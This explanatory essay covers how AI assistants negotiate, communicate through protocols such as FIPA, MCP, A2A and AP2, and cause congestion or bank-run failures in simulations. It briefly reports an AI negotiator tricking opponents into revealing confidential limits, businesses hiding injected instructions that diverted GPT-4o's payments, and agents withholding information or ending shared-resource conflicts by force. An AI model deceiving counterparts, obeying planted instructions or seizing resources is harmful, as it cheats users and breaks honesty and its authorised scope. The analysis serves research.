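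Participants who entered both rounds made their prompts colder and more forceful after seeing their first-round results. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that competitive pressure caused the change. If companies tune their assistants the same way to win better terms, more negotiations may fail, which would hurt users on both sides.

One of the negotiators that claimed the most value tricked its opponents into revealing their confidential limits. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in roughly the bottom eighth of all negotiators. This hurt it in the competition, which counted those ratings, but a user who sells one car and never meets the buyer again might not care. The study covered only single encounters between strangers, so it can't show whether a bad reputation would be enough to discourage such tricks. Newer models may also be harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from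 2024.

### A neutral mediator

Supporters of negotiation can reply that the two assistants don't have to talk to each other. Each can give its user's limit to a neutral mediator, which announces a price if the limits allow a deal and otherwise says only that there is none. Ana's assistant then can't trick Ben's into revealing his 31 points. A weaker model is also less of a handicap, because the assistant only has to know its user's limit, not haggle. Krier's bargaining club works partly this way, since its software holds every owner's private minimum.

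A mediator also reduces the number of messages, because a million assistants can each send it one list of limits instead of negotiating in 500 billion pairs. At the clinic, the mediator could compare all three users' values at once and propose the three-way exchange, which would take effect only if everyone accepted.

But Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to mediators too. If the mediator splits the difference between the limits it receives, both assistants still have reason to exaggerate. It could instead set a price before seeing any limits and let the trade happen only if both sides accept. Lying would gain them nothing, but some good trades would fail because the price was too high or too low. With limits equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a fixed price of 50 achieves 75 percent of the possible gain, compared with 84 percent for splitting the difference when both sides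 exaggerate. For small errands, a rule that no assistant can exploit may be worth losing another 9 percent of the possible gain.

The mediator also has to be neutral. If it belongs to the company behind Ana's assistant, that company could learn that Ben would pay 31 and set the price just below it. An independent operator with a published pricing rule would be safer, and its records could help expose secret agreements among sellers. With enough users, such a mediator would work much like a clearinghouse, except that Ana would start with the 9:00 slot and could keep it unless Ben paid her enough.

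## How assistants exchange messages, from the contract net to today's standards

Before Ben's assistant can rank the 9:00 slot, pay for it or negotiate over it, it has to reach the clinic's computer and send a message the computer can interpret. The protocol has to settle seven things: how the assistant finds the clinic's system (discovery), how each side identifies the other (identity), how the assistant shows that Ben has let it book and pay for him (authority), what "9:00 for $15" means to both sides (meaning), who replies next (order of turns), when the booking becomes binding (commitment), and what Ben can do if the clinic then gives his slot to somebody else (remedy).

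Computer scientists have designed protocols for this kind of exchange since around 1980. The early ones focused on what messages mean and the order in which they are sent, while the current ones do more to address identity and authority. None of them includes a rule for deciding which of three patients gets a 9:00 appointment.

### The contract net, step by step

Reid Smith designed one of the first protocols for computers that work together on a large problem. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, illustrates it with a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some of the computers, or nodes, can process signals but have no sensors, while others have sensors but little processing power, so the two kinds have to find each other. A node that hands out a task is the manager, and a node that carries it out is the contractor. Any node can take either role, and many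 have both at once.

1. The manager announces the task. Its message has a short description of the work, the conditions for bidding (here, having a sensor and being in the right area), the information that each bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. Nodes that meet the conditions compare the announcements they have received. Each sensor node prefers the nearest manager and bids just before that manager's deadline, giving its position and a list of its sensors.
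3. The manager awards contracts to the bidders that together cover its area with a good mix of sensors. In Smith's example, a node offers three sensors and gets a contract to use two of them.
4. The contractor reports its results, either in stages or all at once. The manager can end the contract early with a termination message.

Bids are binding, and a node may have several open at once, so it can win more contracts than it can carry out immediately. Smith's nodes put the extra work in a queue, but a patient who wins three appointments for 9:00 can't queue them. Smith called his choices tentative and considered two alternatives. Letting nodes refuse awards would take at least one more message each time, and allowing only one open bid per node would leave nodes idle while they waited for an answer.

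Smith also planned for times when most nodes are busy. Task announcements then get no bids, and repeating them only clogs the network. Instead, an idle node announces that it is free, and a manager sends it a task directly. A clinic could similarly advertise a cancellation, so that it doesn't have to answer everyone who asks whether there has been one.

The protocol can still lead to quite different results at the clinic with the same sequence of messages, depending on what the bids state. Suppose the clinic is the manager and offers its slots one at a time, starting with 9:00. If each bid has to state what the slot is worth to the patient, Ana wins 9:00 with 60 points, Chloe wins noon with 45, and Ben gets 15:00, for a total of 110. If each bid has to state how much the patient would lose by taking the next slot instead, Ben wins 9:00 with 31, Ana wins noon with 40, and the total is 130.

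Smith left the content of bids to whoever sets up the system. He could assume bids were honest because his nodes were all working on the same problem. He thought the protocol worked best for problems that split into fairly independent pieces, unlike the problem of scheduling three patients who want the same slot.

### Messages defined by belief and intention

The next protocols were meant to give messages a meaning that programs from different makers could share. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a research effort that DARPA, the American defense research agency, began in the late 1980s. It sorted messages into types, such as "tell" for stating a fact. This idea came from the philosophical theory of speech acts, which treats promising, asking and ordering as things people do by speaking. But projects interpreted the types differently, and KQML split into dialects.

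The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body in Geneva, tried to prevent this with formal definitions. FIPA (2002) defines 22 types of message, including "request", "propose", "refuse" and "cancel". In one of its examples, a program called i asks another, j, to deliver a box, and j agrees. The reply has these parts:

| Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | agree | Marks the message as consent to an earlier request |
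| Sender | j | Names the program that agrees |
| Receiver | i | Names the program that made the request |
| Content | Deliver box017 to location (12, 19); order567 has low priority | States the action and any conditions |
| In-reply-to | order567 | Repeats the label that i put on its request |
| Protocol | fipa-request | Identifies the kind of exchange the message belongs to |
| Language | fipa-sl | Identifies the formal language of the content |

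According to *FIPA Compliant Agents*, the only mandatory part of a message is its type. The paper also describes a directory where programs register their services and look up those of others.

FIPA defined "agree" as informing the receiver of an intention. Let α stand for "the sender intends to do this once the conditions hold." With s for the sender and r for the receiver, the definition is:

- Precondition: Bₛα ∧ ¬Bₛ(Bifᵣα ∨ Uifᵣα)
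- Intended effect: Bᵣα

B means "believes." The precondition requires that the sender believes α, so it really does intend to act. It also requires that the sender does not believe the receiver already has a firm (Bif) or tentative (Uif) opinion about α. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe α.

FIPA defined messages this way so that a program that plans its own actions can pick a message by its effect, just like any other action. Frank Dignum points out another advantage in his contribution to *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013). Programs that share such definitions don't have to agree on an exact script before they talk, so they can be more flexible.

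The definitions suit programs that are sincere and want to help each other, but are awkward elsewhere. Taken literally, the precondition rules out reminders, because a clinic that thinks Ben already knows about his appointment may not tell him again. With "cancel", the sender only informs the receiver that it no longer intends the action to happen. To stop something already under way, the sender has to make a separate request, which the receiver is free to ignore.

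### Singh's objection

In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside a program can check what it believes or intends. Suppose the clinic's system agrees to see Ben at 9:00 and then gives the slot to someone else. By FIPA's definition, the system misused "agree" only if it didn't intend to see him when it sent the message. The clinic can reply that it did, and Ben can't show otherwise. Singh (1999) adds that programs built by different people have no uniform way of representing beliefs and intentions, so even access to the code might not reveal what the system intended.

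Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a result. The clinic's offer to Ben would create

C(clinic, Ben, Ben pays $15, clinic sees Ben at 9:00).

Once Ben pays, the clinic is committed to giving him the appointment, and it breaks that commitment if it turns him away. Anyone with the messages, the payment record and the appointment book can check whether the clinic kept it, without seeing anyone's software. The order of messages also matters less. Ben may pay immediately or ask three questions first, as long as both sides keep their commitments.

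By 2013 this was no longer controversial among specialists. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, who include Singh, agreed that meaning in open systems has to rest on social concepts and that FIPA's definitions are unsuitable there. They disagreed about how much commitments achieve. Dignum argued that a commitment by itself has no clear effect on what a program does, so some institution has to react when someone breaks one. Amit Chopra replied that this is a separate matter, and that no institution can react to a broken commitment without a way to detect it. Both points seem right, but Dignum's matters more to Ben, who gains little from proof of a broken promise if nobody will act on it.

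Two systems can also disagree about a commitment when their messages cross. If Ben accepts an offer just as the clinic withdraws it, his assistant may treat the offer as binding while the clinic's system treats it as withdrawn. The same words can create different commitments in different places. In Singh's example, a price quote is a firm offer in most shops, but on a stock market it only reports the last trade. He therefore advised each community of users to define its own messages publicly instead of looking for one set that works everywhere.

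### Connecting to tools and to other assistants

Today's protocols start from simpler definitions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to outside systems such as calendars and databases. A clinic could use it to offer one tool that lists open slots and another that books them. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the version of 28 July 2026 was still the latest in early September.

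That version removed the opening handshake and the sessions that linked one request to the next. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026), every request now includes the protocol version it uses and what the calling software can do. If a server has to keep information between requests, it issues a handle, such as a booking number, and the assistant sends it back with the next request. These changes make it easier to run a busy service on many machines.

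Assistants are also advised, but not required, to identify themselves with each request, and the software's name doesn't show whom it is working for. Permission is a separate matter, and the Model Context Protocol project's blog lists stricter authorization among the main changes.

MCP treats the clinic's system as a tool. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, treats it as another assistant that can ask questions and take its time over an answer. Its version 1.0 dates from 12 March 2026, and the project has since joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's guide describes four basic objects:

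- An agent card is a file that states what a system is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
- A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a current state and a history.
- A message can contain text, files, links or structured data.
- An artifact is whatever the task produces, such as a booking confirmation.

The A2A specification's principle of opaque execution lets systems work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. FIPA defined messages by what goes on inside the sender. A2A avoids Singh's objection to this by leaving the sender's internal state undefined, but it doesn't define messages by public commitments instead. If the clinic's system sends the text "I can do 9:00 for $15," A2A has no rule for deciding whether that is an offer or just information.

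A2A does more to verify identity. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists signatures on agent cards, which let an assistant check that nobody has altered a card since its owner signed it. It also lists connections in which both computers prove who they are, and current versions of OAuth, the standard that lets people give software limited access to an account without handing over a password. An assistant can use a signature to confirm that a card came from the clinic, but it can't tell from the signature whether the clinic keeps its appointments.

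### Mandates for payment

Payment needs stronger proof of authority, since most payment systems assume that a person is clicking the button. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this proof through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has approved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant that the assistant may buy particular things, from a payment mandate, which shows the card company or another provider that the assistant may pay for them. AP2 leaves catalogs, baskets and the like to a separate commerce protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it is designed to work with.

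Both mandates have an open and a closed form. If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign closed mandates for exactly that purchase. If not, they sign open mandates in advance, with limits on what the assistant may buy and spend. The assistant later fills in the details and signs the closed versions with its own digital key. The open mandates name that key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the key.

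AP2 treats the assistant as a possible attacker, so the screen where the user gives consent and the checks on mandates must both run on predictable code, with no language model involved. A persuasive message from a seller might fool Ben's assistant, but it can't raise the limit that Ben has signed. However, one company may play several or all of AP2's roles. A company that runs the assistant, the consent screen and the card account would be checking its own work.

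### One booking from start to finish

AP2 is available as an extension of A2A, and mandates travel as structured data inside A2A messages, as *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* explains. Suppose Ben wants an appointment before ten, will pay up to $20, and won't be available to approve the final details. The clinic charges $15 for 9:00. The booking could go like this:

1. The consent screen shows Ben his limits, and he signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. AP2 is mainly for shopping, so the time limit would probably need a new type of constraint, which the protocol allows developers to add. The mandates should expire as soon as the errand can reasonably be finished.
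2. Ben's assistant fetches the clinic's agent card, checks the signature and logs in by the method on the card.
3. It sends a message asking for an appointment before ten. The clinic's system opens a task, whose state moves from "submitted" to "working", and the assistant can follow its progress.
4. The clinic's system offers 9:00 for $15 and sends a checkout record with the clinic's signature.
5. The assistant prepares the closed mandates and signs them. They contain a hash of the checkout record, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone changed the time or the price, the code would no longer match.
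6. The provider of Ben's card checks the payment mandate against his limits and releases payment details for this purchase.
7. The clinic checks the checkout mandate in the same way and takes the payment. The assistant gets a receipt for the checkout and another for the payment.
8. The task moves to "completed", and its artifact is the confirmation for 9:00.

If the clinic turns Ben away, his assistant can produce the mandates and receipts, which show what each party approved. At least for purchases, this is close to what Singh wanted, a commitment that outsiders can check. But AP2 doesn't specify who judges the dispute or how long anyone must keep the records. The mandates also show only that the assistant stayed within Ben's limits. If the same $15 would have bought an 8:30 appointment, which suited him better, he has no complaint against the clinic.

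Under AP2, an assistant may not present its open mandates to a second seller until the first has rejected them, a rule that resembles an option Smith turned down. This prevents the assistant from buying the same thing twice on one approval. It also limits the problem of assistants that check one balance for several errands at once. But it causes the delay that worried Smith, because the assistant has to wait for each answer before trying to buy elsewhere. The rule doesn't cover free enquiries, so Ben's assistant can still ask ten clinics what they have open.

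### Old and new protocols compared

The table sets the five protocols against the seven things a booking has to settle.

| | Contract net (1980) | FIPA (2002) | MCP (July 2026) | A2A 1.0 | AP2 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Broadcast announcements | Directory of services | List of a server's tools | Agent card | Left to other protocols |
| Identity | Node number | Name in the message | Software should name itself | Signed card, login | Digital keys |
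| Authority | Taken for granted | Not in the message | Permission to use a server | Permission to use an account | Mandate from the user |
| Meaning | Common language, with terms added for each use | Beliefs and intentions | Set by each tool | Left to sender and receiver | Fixed fields and constraints |
| Order of turns | Announce, bid, award, report | Named type of exchange | Request and response | States of a task | Open mandate, closed mandate, receipt |
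| Commitment | Binding bids | Stated intention | None | None | Signed checkout and mandates |
| Remedy | Announce the task again | Failure and cancel messages | Error messages | Cancel the task | Evidence for a dispute |

The standards' own figures suggest that MCP is far ahead in use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Developers' systems often download the same kit repeatedly and automatically, so the number of people using the kits is much smaller, but the growth is hard to dismiss. There is less evidence of A2A's use. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* documents a working service, which shows that a large provider supports the standard but not how many assistants use it.

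AP2 launched with more than 60 supporting firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In July 2026, Lumar's *AP2* still rated the protocol's use as "early pilots". A list of supporters is weak evidence of use, since FIPA had 56 members in 2002.

### Why FIPA saw little use

JADE, a well-known toolkit for building software agents, used FIPA's message types but left out their formal meaning, which Chopra, Artikis and colleagues presume nobody could easily implement. In about 2001, FIPA asked for approaches based on public facts instead of mental states. Andrew Jones and Marco Colombetti were among those who responded, but FIPA kept its original model.

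Another reason was the lack of software to make the ideas easy for ordinary programmers to use. The 2013 paper repeatedly criticizes this lack, including for commitments, so a better theory wasn't enough either. A small fixed set of message types also fitted real business badly, and programmers often put everything into "inform". There was probably also little demand, since few people in 2002 had a program they would trust to book or buy anything.

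Two of these reasons have largely disappeared. MCP's downloads show that programmers now have tools they are willing to use, and millions of people have assistants. Vocabulary is also less of a problem. FIPA's programs needed an agreed term for each concept, but a language model can usually work out that "earliest slot" and "first available appointment" mean the same thing.

Singh's objection still holds, and language models may make it more serious. Two models can interpret the same sentence differently, and nobody can settle a dispute by checking what either one intended. AP2 avoids this problem for payments by using fixed fields and signatures. But if the clinic's system writes that it will hold 9:00 for an hour, the promise is only text in an A2A message. A developer can add a structured "hold" with an expiry time, but unless other clinics adopt the same format, dialects will appear again,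 as they did with KQML.

### Deciding who gets the slot

Suppose all three patients' assistants ask for 9:00 in the same second. The clinic's system opens three tasks, and all three users may have signed valid mandates. A2A has operations for sending messages and for following, listing and canceling tasks, but none for choosing among users who want the same thing. If the clinic's software serves whoever finishes first, it creates a queue with an expected total of 103 points. The standards make requests easier to send, so without another rule they may well make the crowding worse.

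The clinic could add any of the four arrangements. A clearinghouse could publish an agent card and accept each patient's ranking as a task. The task would stay open until the match ran and end with an appointment as its artifact. But the clearinghouse would have to check that each patient submitted only one ranking, because a mandate shows that an assistant may act for Ben but not whether he has another assistant in the same match. A lottery would need the same check.

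Prices are the easiest to add. The signed checkout can show the clinic's current price, and the payment mandate stops the assistant from spending too much. Somebody still has to work out the right prices, which are 15, 5 and 0.

To share data, a clinic could offer an MCP tool that reports open slots and current requests, but the tool would not stop identical assistants from all switching to noon at once. Assistants could use A2A messages to send the sensitivities of the Ripple Effect Protocol, though assistants from different makers would first have to agree on a format.

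A2A's messages work well for direct negotiation, but AP2's mandates are a poor fit. In the three-way exchange, Ben pays both Ana and Chloe, and nobody should be bound unless all three accept. A pair of mandates covers one purchase from one merchant, and AP2 has no way to make several purchases depend on each other. A mediator could act as the merchant, collect Ben's money and pay the other two. But only the mediator's software would then enforce the all-or-nothing condition, and Ben's assistant would have to trust that software.

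## How much is lost without coordination

All four arrangements take money and effort to set up, and some require users to give something up, so they are worth having only if the loss without them is large. In the clinic example, the queue was worth 103 points on average and the best assignment 130, but those numbers are invented. Most of the evidence on larger groups comes from simulations, whose numbers are also partly invented, so it helps to know how researchers arrive at them.

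### How a simulation measures welfare

Researchers give each simulated user true preferences, usually as numbers for what each option is worth to that user. The assistant may see only a written description of these preferences. It then searches, bargains and books. Afterward, the researchers use the true preferences to calculate the value each user got, minus prices and other costs. They add up the results and compare the total with the best possible one, which a computer can find from everyone's true preferences, and with what users would get without assistants.

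The size of the measured loss depends on the scale. The clinic's queue achieves 103 of a possible 130 points, a loss of 21 percent. Some researchers instead score the worst possible outcome as 0 and the best as 1. The worst assignment at the clinic is worth 69 points, so on this scale the queue scores (103 − 69)/(130 − 69), or 0.56, a loss of 44 percent.

The actual total can fall short of the best possible total for two reasons. An assistant may choose badly for its own user, which would happen even if nobody else had an assistant, or the assistants may get in each other's way. Only the second is a loss from poor coordination. One way to tell them apart is to run a single assistant alone and see whether the loss disappears.

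### A market with unlimited tacos

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which assistants order from Mexican restaurants or hire contractors, and other AI systems answer for the businesses. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant has to search and ask to find out which restaurants offer that and at what price.

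Each customer's result is the value of the order minus the price paid. The researchers set the value of a complete order at twice the average price of its items, and an order missing anything the customer asked for is worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants flautas from a restaurant with live music, and flautas cost $11 on average. A complete order is then worth $22. If the assistant buys the flautas for $10 at a restaurant with live music, the customer gains $12, but if the restaurant has no live music, the customer loses the $10.

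When the search tool returned the three businesses that matched best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. With ordinary keyword search, all the models did worse, but the leading commercial ones still beat a rule of always buying from the cheapest restaurant that had the right dishes, without checking for seating or music.

Bansal and colleagues also report that performance falls sharply with "scale", meaning the number of search results, not users. When the list grew from three results to 100, customers' welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was, while Gemini contacted all of them but did no better.

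Part of the trouble was that assistants accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold, although for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors it was only 4.5-fold. Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if the others are no better. The larger danger is that businesses learn to spend their money on fast replies instead of good food. The simulation couldn't test this because its businesses didn't adapt.

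These losses are probably almost all of the first kind. Bansal and colleagues describe no limit on how many customers a restaurant can serve, so one customer's order takes nothing away from another's. These customers would gain a lot from a more careful shopping assistant but little from a clearinghouse or a toll.

### Five times as many messages

Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulation by Rohit Krishnan and the economist Alex Imas in which limited attention is central. Customers look for contractors, and each customer has six weights, adding up to 1, for how much they care about different qualities. The value of a match is the weighted sum of the contractor's scores for those qualities, minus the cost of searching. A match forms only if it is good enough for both sides.

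Krishnan and Imas first compared two ways of matching people in a small market. Under search, customers message contractors one after another until one accepts. Under central matching, the platform draws up a shortlist and settles on terms that suit both sides. Central matching needs fewer messages, so it works better when each message takes a lot of attention. Search works better when messages take little attention. It also works better when customers can't easily describe what they want, as with the repair of a historic staircase, because they can refine their request as they go. When a language model read a free-text description instead of a standard form, the platform had more information about people's tastes, and central matching was the better method in more cases. This supports the hope that assistants could make clearinghouses practical in more markets.

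They then gave assistants to more and more customers. When every customer had one, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 percent to 2 percent, and net welfare fell by 88 percent.

A fixed capacity for replies explains only part of this drop. If contractors had kept sending the same number of replies, the share of messages answered would have fallen to about 10 percent. It fell to 2 percent, so they were sending only about a fifth as many replies as before. Krishnan and Imas don't explain how the flood of messages reduced the number of replies. A real plumber with a full inbox might answer the first twenty messages and ignore the rest, which would keep the number of replies steady.

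The 88 percent is also a fall in *net* welfare, which can drop quickly when costs rise. Suppose a match is worth 0.74 and each message costs 0.02. The customer is 0.54 ahead after ten messages but only 0.06 ahead after 34, a fall of 89 percent, even though the same contractor does the same work.

Adding prices recovered most of the loss. Customers no longer had to message every contractor, and a price could show how much they wanted the job done. But Krishnan and Imas don't report exactly how much of the loss was recovered, how many customers there were, or whether any were too poor to pay, the problem that made prices fail for Ben. Someone would also have to set up the prices. In the pair's related experiments, AI agents left to themselves didn't develop prices, according to the economics blog Knowledge Problem.

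The simulation convincingly shows that universal adoption can wipe out the gains from assistants, but its 88 percent figure isn't a forecast for any real market. The freight simulation, which also had fixed capacity, suggests a smaller loss, because live capacity data raised its total gain by about a fifth.

### Bank runs among language models

Assistants can also do harm by being cautious. One that books early in case of a rush may help start it. A bank run is the extreme case. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated one with 15 AI depositors over twelve rounds.

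In each round, a depositor either keeps its money in the bank or withdraws it. Withdrawing pays 1 for each unit deposited, and staying to the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank has little cash, so withdrawals soon force it to sell long-term assets for 0.85 when keeping them would have returned 1.131.

With equal deposits, the bank survives if eight depositors leave but fails if nine do, in which case the six who stayed get about 0.82 each. A depositor therefore does better by staying only if it thinks the bank has at least a 61 percent chance of surviving. Everyone does best if all 15 stay, but leaving is reasonable for anyone who expects the others to leave.

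Fu and colleagues tried two similar situations. In one, eight lenders can each renew a loan or demand repayment. In the other, 15 backers can pledge money to a project that needs 14 pledges to start. They tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, with five runs of each. All participants in a run used the same model.

The study compared a baseline, in which participants couldn't communicate, with three ways of making promises that the software enforced. With compensation, the bank offers depositors money to promise to stay. With an agreement, it asks them for the same promise without paying. With a coalition, depositors organize themselves and commit as a group. The table gives the baseline and the best of the three for each situation. Each shortfall is the amount of money by which the total fell below the best possible total, calculated from the study's average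 scores and its best and worst totals.

| | Bank run | Loan renewal | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed, baseline | 77% | 83% | 23% |
| Shortfall, baseline | 18% | 26% | 7% |
| Best mechanism | Coalition | Agreement | Coalition |
| Runs that failed with it | 26% | 37% | 14% |
| Shortfall with it | 6% | 11% | 3% |

In the baseline bank run studied by Fu and colleagues, the group ends up with 18 percent less money than the best possible total. This is a large loss, since its members only had to leave their deposits in the bank to avoid it. On a welfare scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the run scores only 0.215. The score is so low because the scale starts at the worst outcome, which still leaves 77 percent of the best possible total.

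Compensation was never the best mechanism, because the promised payments became debts of the bank and weakened it further. This isn't evidence against congestion charges, which bring in money instead of creating debts.

Early promises seem to matter more than paid ones. When participants had committed more than 45 percent of the money within three rounds, 82 percent of runs succeeded, compared with 37 percent when they had committed at most 10 percent. But the researchers didn't assign early commitment at random, and a model that commits readily may stay put anyway.

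The failure rates depend heavily on the setup. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions close to the point of failure, but when they tried easier ones with four of the models, the bank still survived only 3 of 20 runs. The choice of model mattered at least as much. The bank survived every baseline run with DeepSeek's model and none with four of the seven models. With the two GPT-5.6 models, it survived only one run in ten even with coalitions.

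Another cause may be that each depositor reports a probability of withdrawing, and the software then uses it to decide at random whether the depositor leaves. A depositor that reports 10 percent in every round has a 72 percent chance of leaving within twelve rounds. If all 15 do this, about eleven leave on average, which is enough to make the bank fail. In the baseline runs the reported probabilities rose to around 50 percent, so mild caution alone doesn't explain the withdrawals, but it could have started the ones that made other depositors more likely to leave. The instructions also reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals may indicate risk. Fu and colleagues leave a version with yes-or-no decisions for later work.

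### Measures of coordination

The experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measure how well AI agents work together, but they mostly don't put a value on the result. In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a fantasy game. Anthropic tracked the share of proposed code changes that made it into the shared program and the share of code in each agent's files that came from other agents.

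Groups of 80 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed about 900 or more changes, but few were merged because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 did well on both the number of changes proposed and the share merged. But all the games the agents built were bad. A high score shows that the agents avoided interfering with each other's work, which is only part of producing something people want.

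Another test comes closer to measuring a loss. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. With most models, groups chose correctly only 17 to 36 percent of the time, because agents held back what only they knew or gave way to the apparent consensus. Mythos 5 groups managed about 85 percent. Spreading the information across agents therefore led to worse choices, but these agents had a common aim and could talk freely, unlike Ana's and Ben's assistants.

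The closest parallel to the clinics is a job queue on a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled, so the share of capacity lost is unknown.

All the agents were Claude models, often with identical instructions, which made them very similar. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first piece of work the same name. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different companies.

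### Employers and government offices

There is much less evidence from real markets. Shahidi and colleagues cite two works from 2025, one by Wiles and Horton and one by Kessler, for the claim that easily produced, tailored applications may flood employers. They give no figures for how many extra applications there are or how much worse employers choose as a result. They also cite evidence that software help with application essays can significantly raise an applicant's chance of getting hired.

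Help can raise one applicant's chances without creating any jobs. Suppose 100 people apply for 80 jobs and half of them get help. Of the 50 with help, 45 get a job, and of the 50 without, 35 do. A trial that compares the two groups would report a gain of 20 percentage points. But 80 people get jobs with or without the help, so the whole gain came from the applicants without help, and employers had more to read. Help could still do good if it showed employers who suited which job, but a count of hires wouldn't show that benefit either.

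The broadest collection of cases comes from government offices. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* draws on 84 potential cases of flooding in 11 jurisdictions. It concludes that flooding is probably widespread already, mostly because language models make text so easy to write. The cases don't show how many offices have had no surge, or how much the surges cost. Some of the extra requests are welcome, because they come from people who were always entitled to a benefit but found the forms too difficult.

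### The skeptics' case

A skeptic who accepts all these findings could still doubt that a new scheme is needed. The most practical reason is that recipients can use assistants too. In the example of the 100 patients, software could answer all 1,000 requests to the clinics for less than a dollar in total, if each exchange costs as little as having a small model haggle over a used chair. That would remove most of the handling cost in simple cases like this one.

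It doesn't create more appointments, though, or decide who should get the 80 that exist. In Krishnan and Imas's simulation, the contractors already had AI agents answering for them, but those agents were overwhelmed because answering takes computing power. An employer's software also can't restore what cover letters used to show about an applicant.

Platforms also already limit requests. Upwork charges for proposals, and Amazon kept Muse out. A simulation in which anyone can send unlimited free messages therefore exaggerates the loss on such sites. But a fee per proposal is a form of coordination by price, so this objection is stronger against the 88 percent figure than against the case for coordination in general. It's also weaker for government offices, which may have to consider every application they receive.

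Capacity also changes over time. If assistants bring plumbers more work than they can handle, some plumbers will raise their prices or hire help, and others will start new businesses. Simulations with a fixed number of providers therefore describe the first months of widespread use better than they describe conditions several years later. The supply of doctors' appointments and city apartments would take much longer to catch up with demand.

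Some evidence suggests that newer models choose better. In the restaurant market, some businesses hid instructions to AI systems in their descriptions. These instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments but had almost no effect on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also put three agents on the same computers and told each to rewrite one program in a different language. When the agents ran on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, most of the resulting conflicts ended by force or never ended, but 98 percent ended in a truce when the agents ran on Mythos 5.

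Better models should therefore shrink the losses that Bansal and colleagues found. They won't necessarily reduce congestion, because the drivers on Pigou's roads already choose perfectly and still lose 15 minutes each on average. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than any model in the restaurant market, and it still lost the bank in all five baseline runs. In a theoretical model by Acemoglu et al. (2026), better advice can also do harm because people make less effort to learn for themselves when an assistant's recommendations are good enough, and that effort adds to the general knowledge everyone relies on. Past a certain accuracy, this shared knowledge can disappear over time, so total welfare may be highest at an intermediate level of accuracy. The model doesn't show how close assistants are to the point where shared knowledge disappears.

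The hardest objection to answer is that the preferences are invented, because the values researchers choose affect the size of the loss. In the restaurant market, a complete order is worth twice its average price. Suppose an assistant always pays the average price of $10 but gets one order in five wrong. It gains $10 on each of four orders and loses $10 on the fifth, achieving 60 percent of the best total. If a complete order were worth four times its price, the same mistakes would leave the assistant with 73 percent. Simulations are therefore more reliable for showing which arrangement does better than for showing by how much. Project Deal avoided invented preferences by using people's own belongings, but it had no best possible result to compare its outcomes with.

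Simple measures can be justified without knowing exactly how much is lost. A clinic loses little by publishing its open slots or limiting each patient to a few requests, even if congestion turns out to be mild. Requiring everyone to join a clearinghouse needs much better evidence.

### A field experiment that could measure the loss

A trial that gives assistants to randomly chosen people can't provide that evidence, for the same reason that the trial with 80 jobs would mislead. Researchers need to vary the share of people in a market who have one. A home-repair platform, for example, could randomly divide 200 towns into five groups, in which none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its customers get an assistant, and choose those customers at random within each town.

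Comparing customers with and without assistants in the same town would show what an assistant does for its user. Comparing customers without assistants across different towns would show how much worse off other people's assistants make them. The net effect would be the difference in total welfare between towns where everyone has an assistant and towns where no one does.

The economists Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues have already run a trial like this, testing job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in 235 French labor markets with the same five shares. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly from taking jobs that job seekers without help would otherwise have got, especially where jobs were scarce. A trial that looked only at individuals would have missed this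 effect.

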